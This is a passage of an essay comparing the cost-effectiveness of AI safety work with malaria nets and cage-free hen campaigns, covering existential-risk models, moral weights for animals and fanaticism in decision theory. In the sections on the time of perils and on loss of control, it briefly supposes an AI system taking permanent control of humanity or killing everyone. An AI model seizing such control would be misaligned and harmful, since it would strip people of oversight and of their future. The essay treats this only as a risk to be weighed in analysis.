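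Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the gain is:

f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r cancels out because V in the basic formula is now v/r, so raising r lowers V by the same factor. If f is 10% and r is 20%, the project adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.1v. If r is 2%, it adds 0.2 points to the chance of reaching a future worth 50v, which is also a gain of 0.1v.

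An absolute reduction in risk is worth less when r is higher. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when r is 20% and 0.5v when r is 2%. A pessimist should therefore get a smaller benefit than an optimist who enters the same number of points.

Thorstad's r covers all dangers, including AI, so removing a fraction f of the AI risk gains f × v multiplied by AI's share of r. Suppose the other dangers total 5% a century and the risks simply add. Raising the AI risk from 5% to 20% then raises AI's share from a half to four fifths, so quadrupling the risk input makes AI safety work only 1.6 times as valuable.

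Thorstad was arguing against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and in this model it can't be worth more than one extra century. With 8 billion people, though, that century (v) is still 800 billion life-years. A $10 million grant that removed one hundred-thousandth of the total risk would gain 8 million life-years, at $1.25 each. Thorstad accepts that such work could be quite valuable, and in this model its comparison with malaria nets depends on f.

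### The time of perils

The cancellation depends on the risk staying high. Many people who worry about extinction believe instead that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives it.

If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this century, surviving this century is worth v/0.001, or 1,000v, whatever this century's risk is. Removing 10% of a 20% risk gains 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v, and removing 10% of a 2% risk gains 2v. The risk input matters again, because the gain is proportional to it.

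The dangerous period also has to be short for the cut to be worth much. With a 20% risk in each dangerous century, *High risk, low reward* values the same 10% cut at 16v if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. When the danger lasts that long, humanity would probably die out before reaching safety, so surviving this century gains little. A higher risk per century can also lower the value. If the danger lasts five centuries, a given relative cut is worth most when the risk is about 20% a century.

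The next table changes only the horizon. It uses Zhang's cost of $100 million per 0.01 points of risk reduction and assumes a population of 8 billion.

| What the model counts | Value of survival in life-years | Life-years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, 30 years each | 240 billion | 240 |
| The next 150 years | 1.2 trillion | 1,200 |
| The whole future, 20% risk every century | 4 trillion | 4,000 |
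| The whole future, 2% risk every century | 40 trillion | 40,000 |
| The whole future, 0.1% risk after this century | 800 trillion | 800,000 |

AI safety work is more cost-effective than bed nets in every row of the table, given this optimistic estimate of its cost. Whether it is much more cost-effective than the hen campaigns depends on how far into the future benefits are counted. The largest figure also depends on the "time of perils" assumption that the risk of catastrophe is high now but will later fall to a low level.

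One proposed reason the risk would fall so far is that humanity will become wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that humanity had become powerful before it became wise, and Ord hopes that civilisation will mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce the risk so much. Unity, for example, would make countries care about the deaths of foreigners. But this would raise the incentive to prevent extinction at most twentyfold for a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than sevenfold for India or China, which each have more than 15%.

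Leopold Aschenbrenner argues from economics that people spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In his model, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but doubts two of its assumptions. In the model, danger comes from consumption, whereas the danger from AI and engineered pathogens comes from advances in technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

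Settlements on other planets would help protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. An AI able to take over the Earth could probably also reach a colony on Mars.

The argument that matters most for AI safety is that aligned AI would itself bring about the safe period. An AI far more capable than people, and reliably acting in their interests, could detect an engineered virus early, keep rival AI systems in check and help governments avoid war. Humanity may also have to solve alignment only once, if aligned systems can help build aligned successors. In that case, most of the AI risk falls in a single transition. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote as too complicated to settle in one paper, so his case against the time of perils is weakest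 on AI.

Some reasons for doubt remain. A risk of 0.1% a century means surviving for about 100,000 years on average, so the protection would have to last longer than any human institution has so far. Several countries might have aligned AI systems and use them against one another. A single authority strong enough to prevent all of this could also become a permanent tyranny. Future technology will also be more powerful than today's, and by the pessimist's own reasoning, that should make the future more dangerous.

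The mechanism also affects which grants look good. If only aligned AI can end the danger, research that makes alignment succeed is worth most of the 1,000v. Work that delays dangerous AI is worth much less, unless someone uses the extra time to solve the problem. Preventing a nuclear war before the transition is also worth the larger amount, so the hypothesis favours all work on extinction, not just work on AI, over work on health and animals.

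*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) examined the argument for prioritising existential risk that rests on the time of perils hypothesis, and found several reasons to be cautious about that hypothesis. A later assessment, *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, goes further and considers it pretty unlikely that the premises behind the overwhelming value of such work are all true.

An unlikely hypothesis can still account for most of the expected value. This is the main reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, which argues that a very large future stays important unless the chance of reaching near-zero risk is extremely small. In the example above, if the time of perils hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.1 × 20v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v, which is about 21 times its value under constant risk. The hypothesis contributes more than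 half of the total if its probability exceeds about 0.5%. A donor who rejects the conclusion has to be very confident that risk will stay high, or refuse to base the decision on small probabilities of huge benefits.

### Growth and the path of risk

The value of a century and the risk may both change over time. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, *High risk, low reward* gives the gain from removing a fraction f of this century's risk as f × v/r. A 10% cut is then worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 5v at a risk of 2%. If value grows with the square of time, the gains are 4.5v and 495v. Faster growth makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger for people who think the risk is low, because they expect humanity to survive long enough to benefit.

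Muñoz Morán extended this work for Rethink Priorities in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. The report combines four paths for risk with five for value, and it uses steps of a year instead of a century so that it can model projects that last less than a century. One of the risk paths has two "great filters", or dangerous periods, with a safe period after each. One of the value paths is logistic growth, in which value rises very quickly and then levels off at a cap. The table gives the value of cutting the risk by 0.01% of its level for five years. The unit is one year of the world as it was in 2023, or about 6.8 billion years of healthy life.

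| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Falling exponentially | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

For the same cut in risk, the largest value is about 100 million times the smallest. Assuming a time of perils instead of constant risk makes the cut about 18 times as valuable if the value of each year stays the same, and about 160,000 times as valuable under cubic growth, which modellers use to represent expansion through space. Adding a second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth. Even the smallest figure, 0.0005 years, comes to 3.4 million years of healthy life, which would cost about $180 million to buy with malaria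 nets at Duffy's estimate.

In most of the scenarios, a cut in risk that lasts fifty years is nearly ten times as valuable as one that lasts five. Muñoz Morán doubts that many effects last longer than fifty years, since politics and technology change and somebody else would probably have taken the same step later. For example, the next government might repeal a law limiting the computing power used for AI.

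Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* points out that the value is finite in all 20 scenarios, and infers that a scenario with a tiny probability won't overshadow the rest. That inference is too strong, because a one in a million chance of a time of perils with cubic growth would still add 0.05 years to the average, about 100 times the entire value under constant risk and constant value. An average over the table therefore depends mostly on how much probability the modeller gives to its largest cells.

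### Whether the future would be good

All of these figures assume that more human life is better. A commenter on Duffy's analysis for Rethink Priorities estimated that the suffering of farmed animals today is 4.64 times as large as the happiness of all humans. If that is right, another century like this one has negative value, and so does preventing extinction, unless people end factory farming or the future improves in some other way. The estimate depends on contested moral weights, but a cross-cause model that includes hens' welfare when evaluating hen campaigns should also include it in V, and Duffy's does not.

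The future may also be good but fall far short of what it could be. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this is likely. His *Better Futures* (2025) separates the chance that we survive from how well things go if we do. The opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, puts the chance of surviving this century above 80% and the value of the future that follows below 10% of that of the best feasible future.

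If the chance of survival is exactly 80% and a surviving future would be exactly 10% as good as the best feasible one, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 10%, or 8% of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of two points. Keeping the survival chance at 80% but making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

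These numbers measure how much room there is for improvement, not how much a dollar can achieve. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that people may be unable to improve the quality of the distant future. A donor can at least name ways in which AI might kill everyone and pay for research on them. It is harder to identify a grant today that would make the world 2.5 points better in a thousand years, and people might disagree about whether the result was better.

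The 10% figure also shouldn't automatically reduce V in a comparison with malaria nets. A future a tenth as good as the best feasible one could still contain far more happy lives than the present world, and most cross-cause models assume future people will have roughly today's quality of life. The correction applies when a modeller has set V to the value of the best future that technology allows, such as one with a quintillion minds around every star. MacAskill's argument does suggest that some of the best work on AI may improve the future without changing the probability of catastrophe, for instance by affecting who holds power after advanced AI arrives. A model that counts only the benefits of changing p assigns that work no value.

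### Loss of control without extinction

An AI could take permanent control and leave people alive, but Jones, Thorstad and Muñoz Morán model only extinction. Thorstad adds that separating the two outcomes would not make risk reduction more important. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, define survival as avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, so a takeover by AI systems that care about nothing worthwhile would count as failing to survive even if some humans lived through it.

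Shulman and Thornley count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, but they take their AI figure from Ord's 10% estimate for existential catastrophe, which also includes permanent loss of humanity's potential without mass death. If some of that 10% comes from AI takeovers that most people survive, the chance that an American dies in an AI disaster is lower than they calculate.

A modeller can avoid this by giving each outcome its own probability and its own loss. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 2% and the chance of a takeover that people survive is 6%. Someone who counts only people alive now might think the survivors lose a tenth of their welfare, so the takeover adds 0.6 percentage points and the total is equivalent to a 2.6% chance of extinction. Someone who counts the whole future might think the takeover destroys nine tenths of its value, because the AI uses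 most of the resources of space for something worthless. Their total is equivalent to a 7.4% chance of extinction. These two people have the same beliefs about AI, but their risk inputs differ almost threefold, before counting any difference in V.

The loss would be smaller if the AI systems in control had good lives, and larger if they created suffering. Models that count only extinction leave out these possibilities. The omission is worse when a model assumes a time of perils, in which extinction risk is high now but falls later. If an AI ruled the surviving humans forever and prevented every later disaster, extinction risk would fall to almost nothing, and such a model would score that future as a nearly complete success.

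## Global health, animal welfare and moral weights

Whether AI safety work is more cost-effective than other causes also depends on how much good a dollar does in those causes. In global health, much of the evidence comes from trials. In animal welfare, a modeller also needs a moral weight, a number that converts a benefit to a hen or a shrimp into the same unit as a benefit to a person. The top of Rethink Priorities' range for a hen is more than 400 times the bottom.

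### The cost of saving a life

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists the cost per life saved in 2022–2024 for four programmes: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination in northern Nigeria, and $5,500 for malaria nets.

These figures surprise many people because a net costs only about $6 to provide. GiveWell (2021) used an older grant in Guinea, where $4,500 saved one life, to explain the gap.

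1. The money buys about 1,001 nets.
2. People use about 79% of them, or 795.
3. Each net in use covers 1.8 people on average, so the nets protect 1,431 people.
4. Without nets, about 12 of those people would die each year from any cause.
5. Trials suggest that nets lower this to about 11.4. They last 2.1 years, so they prevent about 1.3 deaths.
6. The donation leads other funders to move some money away from nets, which leaves one life saved.

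In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100 (*Against Malaria Foundation*, 2026). The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as extra, mainly because the Global Fund, the largest funder of malaria programmes, would otherwise have bought some of them.

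Few inputs to an AI risk model have evidence comparable to that for malaria nets. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* uses a review of trials to estimate that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. GiveWell also compared households on either side of borders between provinces that had recently received nets and provinces that had not, and found that net campaigns reduced child deaths.

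Some inputs are uncertain. Malaria's share of child deaths in the country could be 30% higher or lower than estimated, and nobody knows how other funders will react to a grant this large. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, with a middle range of 5.4 to 20.8. If the cost per death averted falls in proportion as cost-effectiveness rises, that range corresponds to about $12,200 down to $3,200 per death averted.

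If each child saved lives another 60 years, bed nets at $5,500 per life saved yield about 11 life-years per $1,000, and vitamin A supplements yield about 17. These estimates exclude nonfatal illness and any effect on later earnings.

### What a cage-free campaign buys

Cage-free campaigns press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. To estimate a campaign's cost-effectiveness, a modeller needs to know how many hens its pledges cover, what share of the pledges companies keep, how many years sooner the change happens because of the campaign, and how much the campaign costs.

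In a hypothetical example, a $500,000 campaign wins pledges covering a million hens. Companies keep the pledges for 60% of those hens, and the change comes ten years earlier than it otherwise would. The campaign gains 6 million cage-free hen-years, or 12 per dollar.

The best-known estimate of how many years of chicken life corporate campaigns affect per dollar is by Saulius Šimčikas. Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* examines past campaigns for hens and for chickens raised for meat. Even on very pessimistic assumptions, these campaigns affected more than one chicken-year per dollar. Šimčikas warned that the figure does not estimate what an extra dollar would achieve. It also excludes the cost of volunteers' time.

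A later analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare*, divides a figure of 54 hen-years per dollar for cage-free campaigns by five, giving 10.8. Its author would have preferred a rerun of Šimčikas's analysis with newer data.

Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens’ welfare?* cites Šimčikas's estimate that companies keep 48% to 84% of their pledges, and an estimate of 60% from the research group Founders Pledge. Another group found that 63% of companies had made progress in 2020, although making progress is easier than fulfilling a pledge.

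The number of years is harder to estimate because it depends on what companies would have done without the campaign. The Humane League, which runs such campaigns, leaves it out. According to *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns*, the group takes the number of hens the pledges cover, multiplies it by the fulfilment rate and by its share of the credit, then divides by the cost of winning and enforcing them. If it took full credit for the invented campaign above, it would report 1.2 hens per dollar instead of 12 hen-years per dollar.

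The Humane League leaves out the duration of the benefit because it finds no evidence that campaigns merely speed up a change that was coming anyway. But if companies would never have changed on their own, hens benefit for more than ten years, so the omission understates the benefit by the group's own reasoning.

### From a hen's year to a DALY

Rethink Priorities calculates the value of a year a hen spends outside a cage from her welfare range relative to a human's. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare an individual can have at a given moment. The worked example uses round, illustrative numbers.

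1. A hen's welfare range is 10% of a human's. If a human's welfare runs from −50 to 50, hers runs from −5 to 5.
2. In a cage, she is halfway down the negative part of her range, at −2.5.
3. In a cage-free barn, she is a quarter of the way down, at −1.25.
4. The move gains her 1.25 points. A year of healthy human life is worth 50, so each hen-year outside a cage averts 1.25/50, or 0.025 DALYs.

Using the published median for chickens of 0.332, instead of 0.1, raises the gain to 0.083 DALYs per hen-year. At 10.8 hen-years per dollar, $1,000 then averts about 900 DALYs, roughly 80 times as many as the same amount spent on nets. The CCM's default figure for a cage-free campaign was 714.

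The example assumes that an animal's worst experiences are as bad as its best are good. If a hen's welfare instead ran from −9 to 1 while a human's still ran from −50 to 50, her welfare range would still be 10% of the human's. But a quarter of the negative part would be 2.25 points, so the same improvement would avert 0.045 DALYs a year, nearly twice as many as in the example.

A welfare range compares how intense an animal's experiences can be at a given moment with how intense a human's can be. The value of a whole life also depends on how long it lasts, so a welfare range of a third for chickens does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. An animal with a range of 0.5 and a ten-year lifespan has a sixteenth of the total capacity for welfare of a human who lives to 80. Total capacity doesn't matter for a campaign that improves hens' lives, because the campaign changes how the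 hens feel during a given number of years.

### How Rethink Priorities estimates welfare ranges

Nobody can directly measure the intensity of a shrimp's pain, so between May 2021 and October 2022 Rethink Priorities looked for traits that might go with more intense feeling. Its two moral assumptions were that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly (hedonism) and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

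The researchers began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. These feelings may mark information as good or bad, give an animal a common scale for comparing options, or help it learn. On each theory, animals with richer emotions or more complex decisions might have a wider range of feeling. The team then searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for evidence of more than 100 such traits, or proxies. These include parental care, having a concept of oneself, and reversal learning, which is the ability to switch to another behaviour when one stops bringing a reward.

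Rethink Priorities then used several models to turn the proxies into numbers. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, describes a weighted mixture of three. One gives every species the same welfare range, another uses the number and density of neurons, and the third, which contributes most of the result, adds up 48 behavioural proxies. Rethink Priorities itself writes that it left the equality model out of its published estimates because critics could accuse it of favouring animals. Including that model can make a large difference, since even a 10% weight on it keeps an animal's average range at 0.1 or more, assuming the animal is sentient.

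The team also allowed for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than people do. It gave a 40% chance that this rate roughly tracks the speed at which a flickering light starts to look steady to the animal. With this adjustment, some animals can have a wider welfare range than humans.

Finally, the estimates account for the probability that each species is sentient, meaning that it can feel anything at all. The project's technical note, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes Monte Carlo simulations over the possible models, proxies and probabilities of sentience. The results for five of the 11 species are as follows.

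| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

Bob Fischer, who wrote up the estimates, has since published a book with similar ones.

Models that use expected values must average these ranges, and the result depends on which species is the unit of measurement. Philosophers call this the two envelopes problem. Suppose a hen's welfare range is equally likely to be 1% or 100% of a human's. If the human's range is fixed at 1, the hen's averages 0.505. If the hen's is fixed at 1, the human's is either 100 or 1 and averages 50.5, which makes the hen's about a fiftieth of the human's. The same beliefs give answers that differ 25-fold. Medians avoid the problem because they give the same ratio whichever species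 is the unit, but they ignore how far the upper end of a range extends. For shrimp, the 95th percentile is 37 times the median.

Folding the probability of sentience into a single weight also hides the difference between a 50% chance that a chicken suffers as much as a person and a certainty that it suffers half as much. The expected benefit of helping the chicken is the same, but donors who dislike gambles may treat the two cases differently. For this reason, the newer Rethink Priorities model keeps the probability of sentience separate from how much an animal would suffer if it were sentient.

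### What the critics dispute

Welfare ranges measure how intense feelings can be, so a donor who thinks that friendship, knowledge or achievement also matter may find the animal figures too high. Rethink Priorities replies that pleasure and pain also matter on most other theories of welfare, and that rejecting hedonism might lower the animal figures by about two thirds but not much more. Such conversions are incompatible with some moral views.

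Brobin mainly criticizes the model that adds up proxies. The model counts each trait as present or absent, so a shrimp and a bonobo both score as social even though a bonobo's social life is probably far more complex. Adding thousands of narrower proxies might widen the gap between species, since cognitively complex animals probably have more of them. It is also unclear whether some proxies affect the intensity of experience at all. Anxiety might make an animal's worst experience more intense, or it might crowd out other emotions and leave that experience no more intense than before. And if proxies multiply one another's effects instead of adding to them, the results change completely.

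Fischer agreed with all of these points but noted that the errors run in both directions. Scoring traits by degree would lower some estimates, while filling gaps in the research would raise others, especially for fish and flies, because the method counts a missing study against an animal. Rethink Priorities accepts that its figures may be too high because its literature review found few traits to be absent, although many animals probably lack some of them. It thinks a discount of 25% to 50% for this could be reasonable, but not one of 90%.

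It also says that some results look wrong. The researchers found it implausible that bees have a wider range than salmon, but left the result alone because they knew of no principled way to correct it.

Fischer has "never taken the precise numbers all that seriously" and calls the models toys. The case for them rests on two starting assumptions: that differences between species are probably small if hedonism is true, and that researchers should not assume differences they can't justify. A reader who thinks researchers should have to justify assuming similarity instead could reach much lower numbers from the same studies. These starting assumptions may therefore matter more than the literature review, and a donor who finds 0.332 too high should probably question them before the list of proxies.

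Neuron counts are the most popular alternative. A chicken has roughly 220 million neurons and a human 86 billion, so if welfare range were proportional to neuron count, a chicken's would be about 0.0026 of a human's, less than a hundredth of the published median. Rethink Priorities and Brobin both doubt that neuron count is a good guide. Many neurons may handle tasks unrelated to feeling, such as arithmetic, and neurons differ in size, firing rate and number of connections. Rethink Priorities adds that some ways of using neuron counts would raise the figures for invertebrates.

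Proportionality is also only one possible rule. In the comments on Brobin's post, Vasco Grilo considered setting an animal's welfare range to its neuron count as a fraction of a human's, raised to a power between 0 and 2. A power of 0 gives all animals the same welfare range, and a power of 0.188 fits the estimates in Fischer's book well. For a hen, that power gives about 0.33, almost exactly the published median.

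### How far the animal figures fall

The next table varies only the welfare range, keeping the campaign at 10.8 hen-years per dollar and the gain at a quarter of the negative range. The last column compares each result with nets at 11 life-years per $1,000.

| Assumption about hens | Welfare range | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 95th percentile | 0.869 | 2,300 | 215 times |
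| Published median | 0.332 | 900 | 82 times |
| Median, cut by two thirds for rejecting hedonism | 0.11 | 300 | 27 times |
| Proportional to the square root of neurons | 0.05 | 140 | 13 times |
| Proportional to neurons | 0.0026 | 7 | 0.6 times |
| Published 5th percentile | 0.002 | 5 | 0.5 times |

At the median welfare range for hens, hen campaigns are about eight times as cost-effective as bed nets even if a dollar buys just one hen-year, as in Šimčikas's very pessimistic case. A donor who prefers nets because hens matter less therefore has to give hens a very low moral weight or doubt several inputs at once.

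In the CCM's published results, the large AI misalignment project averted 1,611 DALYs per $1,000. Compared with the hen campaigns in the same table, the project is more cost-effective at the median welfare range, but by a factor of less than two, and it is less cost-effective at the 95th percentile. If welfare is proportional to neurons, the project is over 200 times as cost-effective as the campaigns. Halving or doubling the risk input changes the comparison much less than the choice of welfare estimate does.

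Results for shrimp vary even more. *Discussions of P(sentience) of small animals miss the point* applies the same powers, from 0 to 2, to a programme that pays for stunning shrimp before slaughter. The programme is 1.68 million times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities at a power of 0, about 1.7 times at a power of 1, where welfare is proportional to the number of neurons, and about 0.0000017 times at a power of 2. Raising the probability that shrimp are sentient from 20% to 40% would only double the result.

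Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the probability of sentience below 30% for chickens or below 1% for shrimp. It is 65% confident that chickens and the other farmed vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of a human's, assuming that these animals are sentient and that hedonism is true.

### AI risk and the life-years of a saved child

A higher estimate of AI catastrophe risk raises the value of AI safety work and also lowers the value of bed nets, because a child saved by a net in 2028 may die in a catastrophe in 2040.

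In an invented case, a child would otherwise live exactly 60 more years, and humanity faces a constant 1% chance of extinction each year. The chance of still being alive after t years is 0.99^t, and the expected number of years is:

(1 − 0.99^60) / 0.01 ≈ 45

The child loses a quarter of those 60 years in expectation, and the cost per life-year gained from nets rises from about $92 to about $121. At an annual risk of 0.1%, close to Carlsmith's original estimate, the child can expect to live 58 of the 60 years, and the cost barely changes.

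The timing of the risk also matters. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 45% over 60 years. If all of that risk fell in the tenth year, the child could expect only 37 more years. People who think the danger is both high and near should therefore discount the value of nets by more than the constant-risk formula gives.

This adjustment should use the probability that the child dies or loses the benefit, which may be lower than the probability of catastrophe used to value AI safety work. If half of all AI catastrophes are takeovers that most people survive, a 20% chance of catastrophe implies about a 10% chance that the child dies in one. AI might also make a saved life longer or better through new medicines, which would raise the value of bed nets.

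Health charities' models have mostly assumed a stable world. GiveWell does not list AI among the main uncertainties for its Congo grant, which concern other funders, the charity's limited experience of running distributions, and the workload of its local partners. In 2022 GiveWell discounted later benefits by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for upheavals such as catastrophe, political instability or a major change in economic structure. Those 1.4 points exceed the constant yearly risk that most forecasts of AI catastrophe imply, but they also have to cover every other kind of upheaval.

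Deena Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, writes that global health philanthropists have historically assumed the future will be relatively similar to the past. Mousa has invited proposals for health and economic projects suited to a world transformed by AI.

The model behind the Cross-Cause Fund does include the effect. At launch, Rethink Priorities staff set the default discount for funds outside AI at 40%, after informally asking several people who work on AI or on setting priorities. Raising the discount to 90% gave AI safety only a little more money and reduced the total for the catastrophic-risk funds, probably because the discount also applied to the funds for nuclear weapons and pathogens.

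The current version of the Rethink Priorities model separates two effects that the single percentage combined. It models extinction cutting a fund's benefits short, and it gives each fund a multiplier for any other effects of AI on its work. The multiplier is below 1 if AI makes the fund less useful, for example by undermining its plan, and above 1 if AI helps, perhaps by speeding up research. This is an improvement because a fund for vaccine research and a fund for cage-free campaigns might face the same extinction risk but be affected very differently by AI progress.

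### How AI progress could shorten a campaign's effects

Most of the deaths that bed nets prevent would have happened within about two years of the nets' distribution. Cage-free pledges take longer to benefit hens because companies need years to carry them out, and the benefit then depends on the egg industry staying much as it is.

Suppose a campaign gets hens out of cages in 2029, ten years earlier than would have happened without it. Suppose also that AI ends egg farming in 2033, which might take only a cheap egg substitute. That year is the 2026 summit attendees' median date for AI that could do most jobs. Only four of the ten years would then count toward the campaign's benefit. At the median welfare range, it would avert about 360 DALYs per $1,000 instead of 900, still more than 30 times the undiscounted figure for nets.

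That is close to the fastest plausible case. AI that can automate jobs may not quickly change what people eat, because farmers, shops and regulators may all move slowly. AI could also make caged farming cheaper and so prolong it, in which case a pledge or law won today might protect hens for longer than the model assumes. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger. A single discount for all animal work also can't account for the difference between a pledge due in 2027 and a research programme that might produce results in 2045.

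*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* calls for more careful evaluation of projects both inside and outside AI. One participant in that discussion argues that donors need to know whether something else would now do much more good, not only whether existing work is still useful. The participant would be surprised if the best causes were nearly the same whether or not transformative AI is close. On the figures above, cutting the estimated cost-effectiveness of hen campaigns by 60% does not put nets ahead of them, but it could easily put an AI project ahead, because the estimates for hen campaigns and the AI project were within a factor of two before the cut.

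### Extinction and factory farming

Human extinction would also end factory farming. If a caged hen's welfare range is 0.332 of a human's, and her welfare is halfway between neutral and the worst she can experience, each year of her life offsets about a sixth of a year of healthy human life. On these assumptions, six caged hens per person would cancel the value of all human life. There are far fewer caged hens than that, but a full count would also include chickens raised for meat, farmed fish and shrimp.

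When Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, its cross-cause model scored catastrophic-risk funds only by expected years of life saved and animal funds by years of animal suffering avoided. The model therefore counts the full benefit of an AI safety grant to the people it keeps alive, without subtracting anything for the animals they farm. Rethink Priorities said it might later add effects that cross from one cause to another.

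The effect of leaving out farmed animals depends on how long factory farming would last. The commenter on Duffy's analysis put the suffering of farmed animals at 4.64 times the happiness of all humans. If a year of all humans' happiness counts as 1, a year of the present world is worth −3.64. If factory farming ends after 50 years and everything else stays the same, those 50 years are worth −182 and each later year is worth 1. Over 1,000 years the total is 768, compared with 1,000 when animals are left out. Over 150 years the total is −82, so preventing extinction would do harm.

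Donors who justify AI safety work by its benefits over the next few generations are therefore more exposed to this problem than those who count the distant future, unless they give farmed animals little weight. The problem also affects the case for malaria nets, because a child who survives will probably eat animals for decades, and GiveWell's calculation doesn't account for that.

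## Attitudes to risk and very small probabilities

All the comparisons so far use expected value, which can rank a project far above malaria nets even when the project will almost certainly achieve nothing. The CCM's large AI misalignment project is an example. Many donors dislike such gambles, and some decision rules that account for this rank AI safety work below doing nothing.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), by Laura Duffy, begins with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The expected values are 9.9 and 12 lives, so maximising expected value means choosing the second option, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. A one in 100 billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people also has an expected value of 12 lives.

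### Fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any certain, finite benefit is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough prize, however small that chance is, as long as it is above zero. Ranking options by expected value implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, because a bigger prize can always make up for a smaller probability.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) gives the example of a donor with $2,000. The donor could buy bed nets that are certain to save one life, or fund research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research might allow infinitely many happy lives. Funding it has the higher expected value even if the donation has only a one in 10^100 chance of making the research succeed.

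Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong but argues that the alternatives are worse. One argument, from Nicholas Beckstead, starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better. Lowering the probability by another millionth of its value also seems worthwhile if the number of lives again grows enormously. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than saving one life for certain.

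Someone might reject one of the steps. Wilkinson's next argument, which doesn't depend on expected value either, is about the problems with doing so. Suppose no prize at some tiny probability is good enough to beat saving a life for certain. Could a prize at that probability beat a much smaller certain benefit, such as curing a headache?

- If it could, the ranking depends on scale. Multiplying both the headache cure and the prize by the same large number turns the first into something as good as a saved life, and the preference disappears, although the two choices have the same structure.
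- If it could not, then somewhere between the tiny probability and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, where no prize at the lower one beats even a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism. The second is the main objection to any fixed threshold, because a difference in probability too small to measure can outweigh any number of lives.

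Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on events they cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. For example, a donor who gives less weight to extra value the more value the world already contains will give less weight to a future benefit if past lives went better.

Philosophers still disagree about how to treat very small probabilities. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) defends the common-sense view that some probabilities are too small to justify giving up a sure benefit. Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defends a form of fanaticism limited to rescues and argues that it is compatible with some ways of discounting small probabilities.

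### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Nicholas Smith argues that people have limited time and cannot calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any reasonable rule must allow a margin of error around zero. Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long run of similar choices, but nobody lives long enough to make enough long-shot bets for one to win.

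Wilkinson replies to Smith that the threshold would need a margin of error too. A donor who may ignore probabilities below one in a million may then ignore those below two in a million, then three, and eventually all of them. Wilkinson replies to Monton that many people make moral choices, so long shots can benefit the world even if most donors never see a success. This reply is less convincing for extinction risk, because grants to prevent an AI catastrophe all affect the chance of the same event and can't average out like independent bets.

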